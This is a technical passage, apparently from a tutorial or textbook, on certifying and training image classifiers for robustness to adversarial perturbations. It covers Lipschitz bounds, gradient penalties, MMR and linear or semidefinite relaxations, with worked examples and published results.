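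The derivation below gets such rules from matrix norms, so its constants may differ from those in the paper. A layer's gain, or Lipschitz constant, is the largest factor by which it can enlarge a change in its input. If a layer has gain g and its output has changed by r, its input must have changed by at least r/g.

The softmax at the output turns logits into probabilities without changing their order, so we can start from the logits. An adversary can close a margin of m_k by lowering the correct logit and raising the rival one by m_k/2 each. This is the smallest change that closes the margin in both norms, with size m_k/2 in the ℓ∞ norm and m_k/√2 in the ℓ2 norm. The smallest margin gives the starting value.

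A fully connected layer computes Wx + b and usually applies a ReLU to each entry. The bias b cancels when we subtract one output from another, so changing the input by δ changes Wx + b by Wδ. By the definition of a matrix norm, ‖Wδ‖ ≤ ‖W‖‖δ‖. A ReLU never widens the gap between two numbers, so it has a gain of at most 1, and the whole layer has a gain of at most ‖W‖. For ℓ∞ changes, ‖W‖ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. For ℓ2 changes, it is the largest singular value of W, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector.

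A convolution slides small filters across the image. It is a linear map, so the same rule applies, but its matrix is enormous and mostly zeros. The ℓ∞ norm is still easy to compute. Each row contains the weights of one filter, so the norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any filter. For ℓ2 changes, we can split the convolution into two steps, first copying out the k × k patches of the image and then multiplying each patch by a small matrix K that has one row per filter. With a stride of 1, each pixel appears in at most k² patches, so copying increases the ℓ2 norm by at most a factor of k, and the gain of the convolution is at most k‖K‖.

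This shortcut can give the exact gain or overestimate it. A 3 × 3 filter that averages nine pixels has ‖K‖ = 1/3, so the shortcut gives 1, which is right for a large image. A 3 × 3 filter that copies the central pixel has ‖K‖ = 1, so the shortcut gives 3, although the true gain is 1.

Max pooling keeps the largest value in each block of the image. The maximum of a block cannot change by more than the block's most altered entry does, so the ℓ∞ gain is 1. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) uses the layer's matrix of derivatives to show that the ℓ2 gain is also 1 for non-overlapping 2 × 2 blocks. Overlap raises the ℓ2 gain to as much as 2 for 3 × 3 blocks placed two pixels apart, because one pixel can then be the maximum of four blocks.

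Here is the backward pass for an invented network with two convolutions, each followed by non-overlapping max pooling, and then two fully connected layers. The smallest margin is 6.

| Going back through | ℓ2 gain | Smallest change that could alter the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the logits | – | 6/√2 = 4.24 |
| Second fully connected layer | 2 | 2.12 |
| First fully connected layer | 5 | 0.42 |
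| Second pooling layer | 1 | 0.42 |
| Second convolution | 4 | 0.106 |
| First pooling layer | 1 | 0.106 |
| First convolution | 3 | 0.035 |

The certified radius is 0.035. In general it is the starting value divided by the product of all the gains.

The last layer is linear, so instead of using its matrix norm we can divide each margin by the norm of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, as for the linear classifiers of the previous section. This refinement takes almost no extra computation and never makes the bound smaller.

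### What the bound ignores about the input

The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes Peck and colleagues' bounds as functions of the network's parameters. In the derivation above, the input affects the bound only through the margins, and the gains depend only on the weights. The product of the gains is therefore a global Lipschitz constant, and it is quick to compute, as such constants usually are. Peck and colleagues report that computing their own bounds takes time at most linear in the number of parameters and hyperparameters for each sample.

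It also has the usual drawback of ignoring how flat the network is around a particular image. Units that are off near an image pass on no change, but the product still includes their weights. Avant and Morgansen compared certified ℓ2 radii from global and local Lipschitz constants. Using the local constant, which takes into account which units are off, increased the radius by a factor of about 100 in one case (from 0.00051 to 0.052) and about 11 in another (from 0.00039 to 0.0042).

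### How the loss compounds with depth

In the example network from the first section, the input (1, 0) has a margin of 2. For ℓ∞ changes, the adversary must move some logit by at least 1. The last layer has a gain of 1 because it only adds a constant to one hidden unit. The first layer has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), so its gain is 2. The certified radius is therefore 0.5, half the exact radius of 1.

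Half of the radius is lost because the product is computed as if a single change of size ε could move both hidden units by 2ε. No change can do this, since moving both inputs by ε in the same direction moves h1 by 2ε but leaves h2 unchanged, and moving them in opposite directions moves h2 by 2ε but leaves h1 unchanged.

For ℓ2 changes, the starting value and the first layer's gain are both √2, so the certified radius is 1. This is exact because the first layer happens to stretch every direction by the same factor, including the direction that does the most damage in later layers.

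Most layers stretch some directions much more than others, and the resulting looseness in the bound multiplies across layers. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave every positive input unchanged, but each has a gain of 2, so the product of their gains is 4. Five such pairs make a ten-layer network with a product of 4⁵ = 1,024. At the input (2, 1), with the two output coordinates as logits, the exact ℓ∞ radius is 0.5, but the certified radius is about 0.0005.

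That network is contrived, but random weights show a similar effect. Take ten large square matrices with independent normal entries, scaled so that each preserves the length of a vector on average. Each has an ℓ2 norm of about 2, so the product of the norms is again about 1,024. But the product of the matrices has a norm of only about 5.3, because the vector that one matrix stretches most rarely comes out in the direction that the next matrix stretches most.

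### The experiments and the gap

Peck and colleagues tested their bounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found no adversarial change smaller than the bound. Such a change would have exposed a mistake in the proof or the code. The check was weak, however, because the changes the attack found were several orders of magnitude larger than the bounds, so a formula that overstated the certified radius by a factor of 100 could also have passed.

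One of the conference's reviewers of *Lower bounds on the robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2017) mainly criticized this gap. The reviewer argued that either the bounds for the separate layers were too loose, or the attack was finding much larger changes than necessary. The attack was Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by the same amount in a single step. The reviewer suggested trying stronger attacks, and plotting the ratio between the size of the attack's change and the bound for each image instead of separate histograms.

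A linear classifier gives some idea of how much FGSM could contribute to the gap. For an input with n coordinates and a margin with gradient v, the smallest successful FGSM change has an ℓ2 size √n‖v‖₂/‖v‖₁ times the minimum. This ratio is at most √n, which is 28 for MNIST and about 55 for CIFAR-10, and it is only about 1.25 when the entries of v are random normal numbers. FGSM may do worse on deep networks because they are not linear, but it seems unlikely to explain a gap of several orders of magnitude.

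Later work makes loose bounds the more likely explanation. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, studied similar layerwise bounds and found them typically many orders of magnitude worse than their own. Both kinds of bound are valid, so the exact radius must be far above the layerwise one, regardless of what attacks find. Weng and colleagues likewise found that layerwise bounds were often close to zero for deep networks. Their own certified radii were within a factor of two or three of the exact ones on small networks.

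*Connecting Lyapunov Control Theory to Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses a tool from control theory to bound how much a perturbation grows through the layers, and it reports the same pattern. Across several datasets and network depths, no attack violated the bound, but for many datasets the gap between the bound and the attacks' results was wide. The paper suggests that considering only the region of input space that the data occupy could give tighter bounds.

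Peck and colleagues also thought their results suggested that very small adversarial perturbations occur with non-zero probability on natural images. The bounds give little support for this, because a small certified radius does not show that a network is fragile.

### Can such a bound rank or train networks?

Peck and colleagues proposed using the bounds for model selection, to find the most robust of several classifiers. This would work if the bounds were too small by roughly the same factor for every candidate, but the factor can differ greatly between networks. A network with no hidden layers can make the same decisions as the ten-layer network above on all positive inputs, yet its certified radius at (2, 1) is 1,024 times larger. A ranking by certified radius would tend to favour shallow networks whether or not they were more robust.

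Comparing networks with the same architecture and similar training seems more defensible, since their bounds may be loose by similar factors. But checking this requires a tighter bound, which would then be a better basis for the ranking. Certified accuracy can't rank the networks either if every certified radius is below the perturbation budget, because every network then scores zero.

The case for training on the bounds is stronger, because training can change how loose they are. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues that minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss is safer than minimising a lower bound. The optimiser tends to move away from parameters where the upper bound is loose, because the objective is needlessly high there. For example, replacing all the matrices in the ten-layer network with the identity would cut the product of gains from 1,024 to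 1 without changing any decision on positive inputs.

A very loose bound can still push training in a bad direction. If the product of gains is a million and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.1, the lower bound on a margin is about −200,000 and the upper bound on the loss is about 200,000. A network that ignores its input and gives ten classes equal logits has a loss of log 10, or about 2.3, under every perturbation. The optimiser can therefore greatly reduce this upper bound just by shrinking the weights, and may produce a network that is provably stable but useless as a classifier.

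According to the 2018 survey, Peck and colleagues' bounds had not served as a defence. Three of the four authors later proposed a defence based on calibrated predictions, in *Calibrated multi-probabilistic prediction as a defense against adversarial attacks* (2019). Other researchers trained networks on closely related quantities. Parseval networks, which Wong and Kolter describe as similar in spirit, penalise the ℓ2 norms of the weight matrices to keep each layer from amplifying changes to its input. Lipschitz-margin training, which the survey also covers, includes both a Lipschitz bound and the margin in the loss, and it increased the certified radii of large networks.

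## Penalties that enlarge the gradient bound

Hein and Andriushchenko's certified radius is the margin divided by the largest gradient norm nearby, so training can enlarge it by increasing the margin or shrinking the gradients. Cross-entropy already increases the margin, so Hein and Andriushchenko kept it as the loss and added a gradient penalty, which they call Cross-Lipschitz regularisation.

### The penalty and its properties

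For n training points x_i and K classes, the penalty is the mean squared difference between the gradients of two logits:

Ω = (1/(nK²)) Σ_i Σ_l,m ‖∇f_l(x_i) − ∇f_m(x_i)‖².

The norm is ℓ2, and the inner sum runs over all pairs of classes l and m. Training minimises

(1/n) Σ_i L(x_i, y_i) + λΩ,

where L is the cross-entropy loss and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Adding the same function to every logit changes neither the loss, which depends only on the margins, nor the penalty, which depends only on their gradients. In the example network at (1, 0), the two logits have gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), so Ω = 2. Subtracting x1 from both logits changes the gradients to (0, 1) and (0, −1) but leaves the decisions, the loss and Ω the same.

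A penalty on each logit's own gradient lacks this property. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalise the sum of the squared gradient norms, which falls from 4 to 2 in the same example. They argue that their penalty takes less computation because it needs K gradient norms instead of K(K − 1)/2 norms of differences. However, the sum over pairs equals 2K times the summed squared distances of the K gradients from their mean, so both penalties can use the same K gradients.

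The two penalties may also have similar effects. A network can lower its Jacobian penalty without changing its predictions by subtracting a shared function from all its logits, and the lowest penalty it can reach this way is proportional to the Cross-Lipschitz penalty. Guo, Chen and colleagues conjecture in *On Connections between Regularizations for Improving DNN Robustness* (2020) that the two penalties are equivalent up to scale, and they found that the two performed similarly on small two-class networks under four attacks.

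Training a kernel classifier is a convex problem, so every local minimum is a global one. Each logit is a weighted sum of fixed functions, so both the logit and its gradient at a training point are linear in the weights. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, and the penalty is convex because it is a sum of squared norms of linear functions of the weights. In a neural network, the gradient contains products of weights from different layers, so the problem is no longer convex. For shallow ReLU networks, however, *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) gives a convex program that minimises the Lipschitz constant.

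The penalty is only a rough proxy for the bound, because the theorem uses the differences between the correct class and the other classes, while Ω weights all pairs of classes equally. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) contrasts this equal weighting with a penalty on the gradient of the loss, which gives weight only to classes with a non-negligible predicted probability. Halving all the logits cuts Ω to a quarter without changing any certified radius, so only the cross-entropy term stops the optimiser from lowering the penalty by shrinking the logits.

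### The 2017 experiments

Hein and Andriushchenko ran most of their tests on networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 softplus units, which their formula can certify. They compared the penalty with weight decay and dropout in three settings: plain training, training with augmented images (rotated and cropped, for example), and adversarial training in which attacked images made up half of each batch. For each network they measured the average certified ℓ2 radius and the average size of the change their attack needed.

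On MNIST, the penalty clearly improved both measures, with similar or better clean accuracy. Adversarial training also improved both, but augmentation did not, which surprised the authors. On one image of a handwritten 1, the attack needed a change of size 2.6 against the network trained with the new penalty, compared with 1.2 for weight decay and 1.1 for dropout. The authors thought the image altered by 2.6 did lie between a 1 and an 8, so the network's changed decision was arguably correct.

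On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, the penalty did well on clean accuracy and attack distance, but the certified radii were not significantly better. The authors suspect that a single hidden layer is too weak for these images. On a dataset of German traffic signs with 43 classes, dropout had clearly better accuracy, about the same attack distances and slightly smaller certified radii.

For kernel classifiers trained on MNIST, the penalty improved accuracy and attack distance over the standard kernel regulariser. The certified radii were smaller than those of the neural networks, probably because the kernel formula is so loose.

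Finally, they trained 32-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10. The attack needed changes two to three times as large as it did against networks trained with weight decay or dropout, with or without data augmentation. Clean accuracy fell slightly, and training took ten times as long because the software had to differentiate through the input gradients. There is no guarantee for networks this deep, so the attack results are the only evidence that they are robust.

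That attack was fairly weak. It replaces each logit with its linear approximation at the input and finds the smallest valid change that reduces the linearised classifier's margin to zero. A binary search over the size of the drop in the margin then finds a point on the real decision boundary. The attack uses the gradient at the original input, which is the kind of quantity the penalty shrinks. A longer attack distance could therefore mean that the boundary moved away, or only that the gradient stopped pointing towards it. The second case is gradient masking, which *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes as gradients that are not useful for finding adversarial examples.

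### No penalty and almost no radius

The theorem requires the largest gradient in a ball, but the penalty applies only at the training points. A one-dimensional example shows how much the gradient at a training point can differ from the largest gradient in the ball.

Take one training point of class A at x = 0 and one of class B at x = 1. Let the logit of A minus the logit of B be

3 cos(Nπx), with N odd.

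For odd N, the function 3 cos(Nπx) equals 3 at x = 0 and −3 at x = 1, so both points have a margin of 3 and a loss of 0.049. The slope is −3Nπ sin(Nπx), which is zero at both points, so the penalty Ω is 0. The training objective is therefore the same for every odd N, but the decision first changes at a distance of 1/(2N) from each point.

| | N = 1 | N = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at each training point | 0.049 | 0.049 |
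| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 0 | 0 |
| Exact radius | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Radius certified by the theorem | 0.35 | 0.014 |

Nothing in the objective leads the optimiser to choose the first classifier over the second. The linear attack also fails when it starts at a training point, because the gradient there gives it no direction. Goodfellow's staircase would have the same effect at almost every input. More training points would rule out this wave, but if they are evenly spaced, a faster wave that peaks at each of them would cause the same problem. Images have thousands of dimensions, so training points are always sparse.

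A training method can also try to control the gradient away from the training points. Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, prove a bound of the same form as Weng and colleagues' theorem for smooth units. It uses the gradient at the input and the largest curvature of the margin in the ball. In the example, the gradient is zero at the training point, and the curvature there is about 30 for N = 1 and 18,500 for N = 25. The bound certifies radii of 0.45 and 0.018, which are closer to the exact values. Their training method penalises both the gradient and the curvature, so it would strongly favour the first classifier. But the method also measures the curvature only at the training points, so a function that is flat enough there could still drop sharply just beyond them.

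*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) instead samples a random neighbour of each training point and penalises the network if its output changes too much between the two. The paper states that this does not guarantee any particular Lipschitz constant.

### Later tests of the penalty

Trained networks need not behave like the wave. The best evidence that shallow ones do not is in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018). Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein retrained one-hidden-layer networks on MNIST with the Cross-Lipschitz penalty, attacked them with projected gradient descent, and certified them with Wong and Kolter's method, which gives tighter bounds than the original formula. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, the penalized network that did best on certification had 97.5% accuracy under attack and 92.8% certified accuracy, compared with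 97.4% and 83.1% for an adversarially trained network. The penalty therefore made a shallow network about as resistant to the attack as adversarial training did, and much easier to certify.

For somewhat deeper networks, the only evidence comes from attacks. Mustafa and colleagues trained networks with four convolutional layers and attacked them with two versions of projected gradient descent, each with 50 steps and 10 random restarts. On MNIST, the Cross-Lipschitz penalty worked well up to a budget of about 4, beyond which the version with curvature did better. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset with pictures of clothes, the Cross-Lipschitz penalty did worse than the version with curvature, which did worse than adversarial training up to the same budget.

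These budgets are suspiciously large. If they refer to the ℓ2 norm and pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 4 is well above the change of 2.6 that turned a 1 into something close to an 8. High accuracy at that budget would suggest that the attacks missed existing changes that would fool the network.

The strongest test on large networks used a related penalty, the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient on unperturbed ImageNet images. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained a vision transformer with this penalty. They tested it with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes some that do not rely on gradients, using an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Its accuracy under attack was 51.6%, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training, and it took about 60% as much computation to train. *Scaleable input gradient regularization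 for adversarial robustness* (2019) reported a competitive gradient penalty, but said that earlier ones had not matched multi-step adversarial training.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues put much of the difference down to the activation function. They trained a ResNet-50 with the same recipe but different units:

| Units | Gradient penalty, clean | Gradient penalty, under attack | Adversarial training, under attack |
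|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 31.6% |
| GeLU (smooth) | 60.3% | 30.0% | 32.6% |
| SiLU (smooth) | 61.8% | 30.6% | 33.4% |

The gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. A small change to the weights reveals little about where those jumps are, so gradient descent on the penalty is not guaranteed to work.

These results make it plausible that flattening gradients at the data can make deep networks more robust, at least with smooth units. They don't settle whether the two- to threefold gain reported in 2017 was real. Residual networks normally use ReLUs, but the 2017 networks lost little clean accuracy, so their penalty was probably much weaker than the one that ruined the ReLU network here.

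AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on adversarial accuracy, but certificates for deeper networks have improved since 2017. On an MNIST network trained with regularisation, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computed local Lipschitz constants that gave certified radii on average 6.14 times as large as those from a trivial bound.

### Widening the linear regions

Croce and colleagues found a way to make the gradient at a point valid for a whole ball. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions with flat sides, one for each on/off pattern its units can take. The network is linear within each region, so its gradient at x is the same throughout the region containing x.

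The first, d_B, is the distance from x to the nearest side of its region. Within the region, the input to each hidden unit j is a linear function ⟨v_j, x⟩ + a_j, and the unit switches where this is zero. Hence

d_B(x) = min over units j of |⟨v_j, x⟩ + a_j| / ‖v_j‖_q.

The second, d_D, is the distance to the decision boundary if the network were linear everywhere:

d_D(x) = min over rivals k of m_k(x) / ‖∇m_k(x)‖_q.

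The smaller of d_B and d_D is a certified radius. If d_D is smaller, it is also the exact radius, because the nearest point of the linearised decision boundary lies inside the region, where the linear formula is correct. This result is the earlier theorem with R = d_B, and computing the radius takes little more than one pass through the network. In the example network at (1, 0), with ℓ∞ changes, d_B is 0.5 and d_D is 1, so the certified radius is 0.5, half the exact radius.

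In normally trained networks the regions are tiny, so the certificate is worthless. Croce and colleagues therefore train with a penalty that pushes both distances up to chosen targets γ_B and γ_D:

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D).

The penalty is called the maximum margin regulariser (MMR). Since d_D is negative for a misclassified input, MMR also pushes the input towards the correct side of the decision boundary. In practice, it averages over many of the nearest boundaries, not only the closest, so each step moves more of them. Both distances are ratios, so shrinking the logits does not reduce the penalty. MMR also rules out the trick in the wave example, because a ReLU network that is flat at a training point and changes its decision 0.02 away must have a unit that switches in between, which makes d_B less than 0.02.

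They tested whether the first term is necessary by training networks with the second term alone, which, like the Cross-Lipschitz penalty, acts on the gradient only at the training point. The table shows the average ℓ2 radius certified by Wong and Kolter's method and, after the slash, the average size of the changes that Carlini and Wagner's attack found.

| Dataset and hidden layers | Both terms | Decision boundary only |
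|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 | 0.69 / 1.69 | 0.35 / 1.69 |
| MNIST, 10 | 0.48 / 1.48 | 0.20 / 1.62 |
| Traffic signs, 1 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.48 / 0.63 |
| Traffic signs, 10 | 0.64 / 0.67 | 0.12 / 0.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 | 0.50 / 0.85 | 0.31 / 1.30 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 | 0.68 / 1.18 | 0.13 / 1.15 |

Widening the regions raised the certified radius in every row, by more than a factor of five in two of the ten-layer networks. It had no consistent effect on attack distance, and clean accuracy was usually slightly lower. Its main benefit seems to be making robustness easier to prove.

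Pushing the sides away also helps other verifiers, because it leaves fewer unstable neurons. A complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming took almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 MNIST images with an ordinary convolutional network and settled about 1% of them. When the network was trained with MMR, the verifier took 35 to 79 minutes and settled at least 99.3%.

With a one-hidden-layer network on the traffic signs, the certificate gave the exact radius for 12,596 of the 12,630 test images. Exact radii are rarely available, and these made it possible to check an attack's results. Carlini and Wagner's attack, then among the strongest, returned changes at least 10% larger than necessary for 18.5% of the test set. With convolutional networks, the certificate was exact for fewer than 0.1% of images on every dataset.

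The certified accuracies are good but uneven. These are the results for convolutional networks under ℓ∞ changes, on the first 1,000 test images (clean accuracy is for the full test set):

| Training | MNIST, ε = 0.1: clean | MNIST: certified | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255: clean | CIFAR-10: under attack | CIFAR-10: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 75.4% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 99.2% | 0% | 73.0% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
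| MMR | 98.4% | 94.0% | 65.4% | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| MMR and adversarial | 98.8% | 96.4% | 64.6% | 52.1% | 45.8% |
| Wong and Kolter | 98.7% | 95.6% | 61.1% | 53.4% | 52.0% |

The verifiers could prove almost nothing about the robustness of networks from adversarial training alone, but combining it with MMR improved both the attack results and the certificates. MMR is not always better than the simpler Cross-Lipschitz penalty. On the earlier ℓ2 test with shallow MNIST networks, MMR alone certified 91.2%, slightly less than the 92.8% for Cross-Lipschitz regularisation. Adding adversarial training raised MMR's result to 93.6%.

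Each MMR network targets one norm. A follow-up, *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019), combines the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ versions of the penalty and derives guarantees for every norm in between.

Wong and Kolter's networks have the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, at some loss of clean accuracy. Their training loss comes directly from the bound that certifies the network, whereas MMR widens regions, which is meant to help a separate verifier succeed.

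## Training on a worst-case loss from linear relaxations

The Cross-Lipschitz penalty and MMR are extra terms added to an ordinary loss. The second way to train on a bound is to put the bound inside the loss, as Wong and Kolter did. This requires a method that computes a lower bound on every margin, and the bounds must be differentiable in the network's weights.

### The certified loss

Cross-entropy falls as the margins rise, so lower bounds μ_k on the margins, valid for every allowed change, give an upper bound on the worst-case loss:

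max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≤ log(1 + Σ exp(−μ_k)).

The right-hand side is the certified loss. Its derivative with respect to μ_k is −exp(−μ_k) / (1 + Σ_j exp(−μ_j)), so the rivals with the smallest proven margins get the most weight.

With more than two classes, the certified loss can exceed the true worst-case loss even if every μ_k is exact, because the adversary may need a different change to reach each μ_k. Suppose the margins over two rival classes are 1.5 + t and 1.5 − t, and the adversary chooses t between −1 and 1. Both lower bounds are 0.5, which gives a certified loss of 0.79. The true worst-case loss is 0.52, because the adversary can't lower both margins at once.

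### From a triangle to a line

Most methods get the bounds μ_k by replacing each ReLU with straight lines. Suppose we know that the input z to a hidden unit stays between l and u within the perturbation budget. If l ≥ 0 the unit is always on and equals z, and if u ≤ 0 it is always off and equals zero, so neither case needs an approximation. An unstable neuron has l < 0 < u. Its graph runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains this graph is the triangle with those three corners, which has three sides:

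- ReLU(z) ≥ 0
- ReLU(z) ≥ z
- ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper side is the only tight upper line. Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower line, because it never rises above the ReLU.

These lines turn the whole network into a single linear bound:

1. The input to a first-layer unit is ⟨w, x⟩ + b, so its range within the budget is ⟨w, x⟩ + b ± ε‖w‖_q, with q as in Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem.
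2. Draw the lines for every unstable unit in that layer.
3. Write the input to a unit in the next layer as a weighted sum of the outputs of the previous layer. For a lower bound, replace each output by its lower line if its weight is positive and by its upper line if its weight is negative. For an upper bound, do the reverse.
4. Repeat the substitution layer by layer until only the network's input remains. The result is a linear function of the input, whose smallest and largest values follow from the formula in step 1.
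5. Continue through the layers until the same procedure gives a lower bound on each margin.

In the example network at the input (1, 0), take an ℓ∞ budget of 0.75. The inputs to the two hidden units, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, both range over [−0.5, 2.5], so both units are unstable. The upper line is (5/6)(z + 0.5). The margin is 2 + h1 − h2, so h1 gets its lower line and h2 its upper line:

margin ≥ 2 + α(x1 + x2) − (5/6)(x1 − x2 + 0.5) = 19/12 + (α − 5/6)x1 + (α + 5/6)x2.

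With α = 1, this expression is 1.75 at (1, 0), and its two coefficients add up to 2, so the margin is at least 1.75 − 0.75 × 2 = 0.25. The best slope is α = 5/6. The terms in x1 then cancel, as they should, because changing x1 moves both units together. This leaves 19/12 + (5/3)x2, which is at least 1/3. The exact smallest margin is 0.5. Both slopes certify the input at this budget, but Fast-Lip's gradient bound could not, because its certified radius was only 2/3.

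The certified loss is 0.58 with α = 1 and 0.54 with α = 5/6, while the true worst-case loss is 0.47. An optimiser can close this gap without making the network more robust. If it raises the biases of both hidden units by 0.5, their inputs range over [0, 3] and both units are always on. The clean margin is still 2 and the smallest margin is still 0.5, but the bound is now exact, so the certified loss falls from 0.54 to 0.47. In general, the upper line exceeds the ReLU most at z = 0, by u|l|/(u − l), so training on this loss favours units whose inputs stay away from the point where they switch.

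### The semidefinite bound for two-layer networks

Two groups independently introduced training of this kind. The first method, in Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang's *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, starts from the gradient bound rather than the triangle relaxation. Under this bound, an ℓ∞ adversary can lower a margin by at most ε times the largest ℓ1 norm of the margin's gradient.

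For a network with one hidden layer, let w_j be the weights leading into hidden unit j and v_j its output weight for the correct class minus that for the rival. The gradient is Σ_j s_j v_j w_j, where s_j is the slope of unit j's activation function and lies between 0 and 1. The ℓ1 norm of a vector g is the largest value of ⟨t, g⟩ over all t with entries between −1 and 1. The task is therefore to maximise

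Σ_ij t_i w_ji v_j s_j over all t_i in [−1, 1] and s_j in [0, 1].

Each term multiplies two unknowns, which makes the problem non-convex. It resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Raghunathan and colleagues first rescale the s_j to run from −1 to 1. They then use the standard relaxation of MAXCUT, which replaces each unknown number with a vector of length at most 1 and each product with an inner product. Ordinary numbers correspond to vectors along a single line, so the relaxed maximum is at least as large as the true one. The relaxed problem is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex problem that standard software can solve.

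In the example network, the true maximum is 2 and the relaxed maximum is 1 + √2, or about 2.41. At a budget of 0.75, the margin is therefore at least 0.19, a little less than the triangle's 0.25 or 1/3.

The slopes s_j may take any value between 0 and 1 whatever the input is, so the result depends only on the weights. One semidefinite program for each pair of classes covers every image, but each took about 10 minutes to solve, or around 8 hours for the 45 pairs of digits. That would be hopeless inside a training loop. The dual problem gets round this. It has the form

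minimise over c: D λ⁺(M − diag(c)) + Σ max(c_j, 0),

where M is a D × D matrix built from the weights and λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if all are negative. Every vector c gives a valid bound, not just the best one. The optimiser can therefore adjust c together with the weights, and a certificate is available at every step of training. The main cost is finding the top eigenvector of one matrix per pair of classes, and they cut the number from 45 to 9 per step by sampling. Strictly speaking, they added the bound to the classification loss as a weighted term instead of substituting it into the loss, so the method is halfway to a certified loss.

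On MNIST, the trained network with 500 hidden units had a clean error of 4.2% and a proven upper bound of 35% on its error under any ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.1. A projected gradient descent attack raised the error to about 16%.

They also trained networks of the same size with penalties on the weight matrices, using either the spectral norm (the largest singular value) or the Frobenius norm (the root of the sum of squared weights). Projected gradient descent raised the error of both networks above 35%, the most that any attack could cause in the semidefinite network. A stronger attack could not reverse this result, whereas most comparisons of robustness depend on how good the attack is. The result covers only one dataset and one small architecture.

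A likely reason is that the spectral penalty controls a very loose bound. Converting an ℓ∞ budget to an ℓ2 budget multiplies it by the square root of the number of pixels, a factor of 28 for MNIST, and using the product of the two layers' norms loosens the bound further.

### The dual linear program for deeper networks

Wong and Kolter start from the triangle relaxation. Minimising a margin subject to the three sides of every triangle is a linear program, solvable exactly, but it has a variable for every unit in the network, so solving it for each image and each rival class at every training step would take far too long.

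They again used the dual of the linear program, which has the form of a backward pass through the network, much like ordinary backpropagation. Its only free parameters are the slopes α of the lower lines, one between 0 and 1 for each unstable neuron. Every choice of slopes gives a valid lower bound on the margin, so they skipped the optimisation and fixed α = u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. In the example network this gives α = 5/6, which happens to be the best slope.

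The slowest step is computing l and u for the hidden layers, which takes roughly one pass through the network for every input coordinate and another for every unstable neuron. Every step is differentiable, so standard software can train on the result. Training an MNIST network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers took 5 hours on one graphics card and required 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

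With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, that network had a clean error of 1.80%, an error of 4.11% under projected gradient descent and a certified error of 5.82%. Its adversarial accuracy is therefore between 94.18% and 95.89%, a narrow range for the time. The same architecture with ordinary training had a clean error of 1.07%, but the attack raised its error to 81.68% and the method could certify nothing. Training on the worst-case loss increased clean error more on harder data. On Fashion-MNIST, the clean error rose from 9.4% to 21.7%, and the certified error was 34.5%.

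It is tempting to compare 5.82% with the semidefinite method's 35%, but much of the difference comes from the architecture. Raghunathan and colleagues obtained a network from Wong and Kolter with the same 500 hidden units as their own, and applied both bounds to both networks:

| Bound used in training | Error under attack | Error certified by semidefinite bound | Error certified by linear program |
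|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Linear program | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Under the same conditions, the linear program reduces the certified error from 35% to 26%, and the rest of the reduction comes from using a deeper convolutional network. The table does not show which of the two networks is more robust, because the true error is between 15% and 35% for one and between 22% and 26% for the other.

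Each bound is nearly useless on the network trained with the other, although both networks are fairly robust. Training on a certified loss evidently makes a network easy to verify by one particular method, but not necessarily by others.

### CROWN and the choice of slope

The slope of the lower line matters because a poor choice in one layer widens the ranges in every later layer. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) introduced CROWN, which chooses the slope for each neuron separately. It uses slope 1 if u ≥ |l| and slope 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. It also handles smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, using tangents and chords as the lines.

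They compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, a method by Weng and colleagues that uses parallel lines as Wong and Kolter do. On a four-layer MNIST network and a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, CROWN's certified radii were 19% to 26% larger, and CROWN took at most about twice as long. CROWN's rule for choosing the slope is a heuristic and can give a weaker bound than the parallel line. In the example network, u = 2.5 and |l| = 0.5, so CROWN picks slope 1 and gives a margin of 0.25, while the parallel line gives a margin of 1/3.

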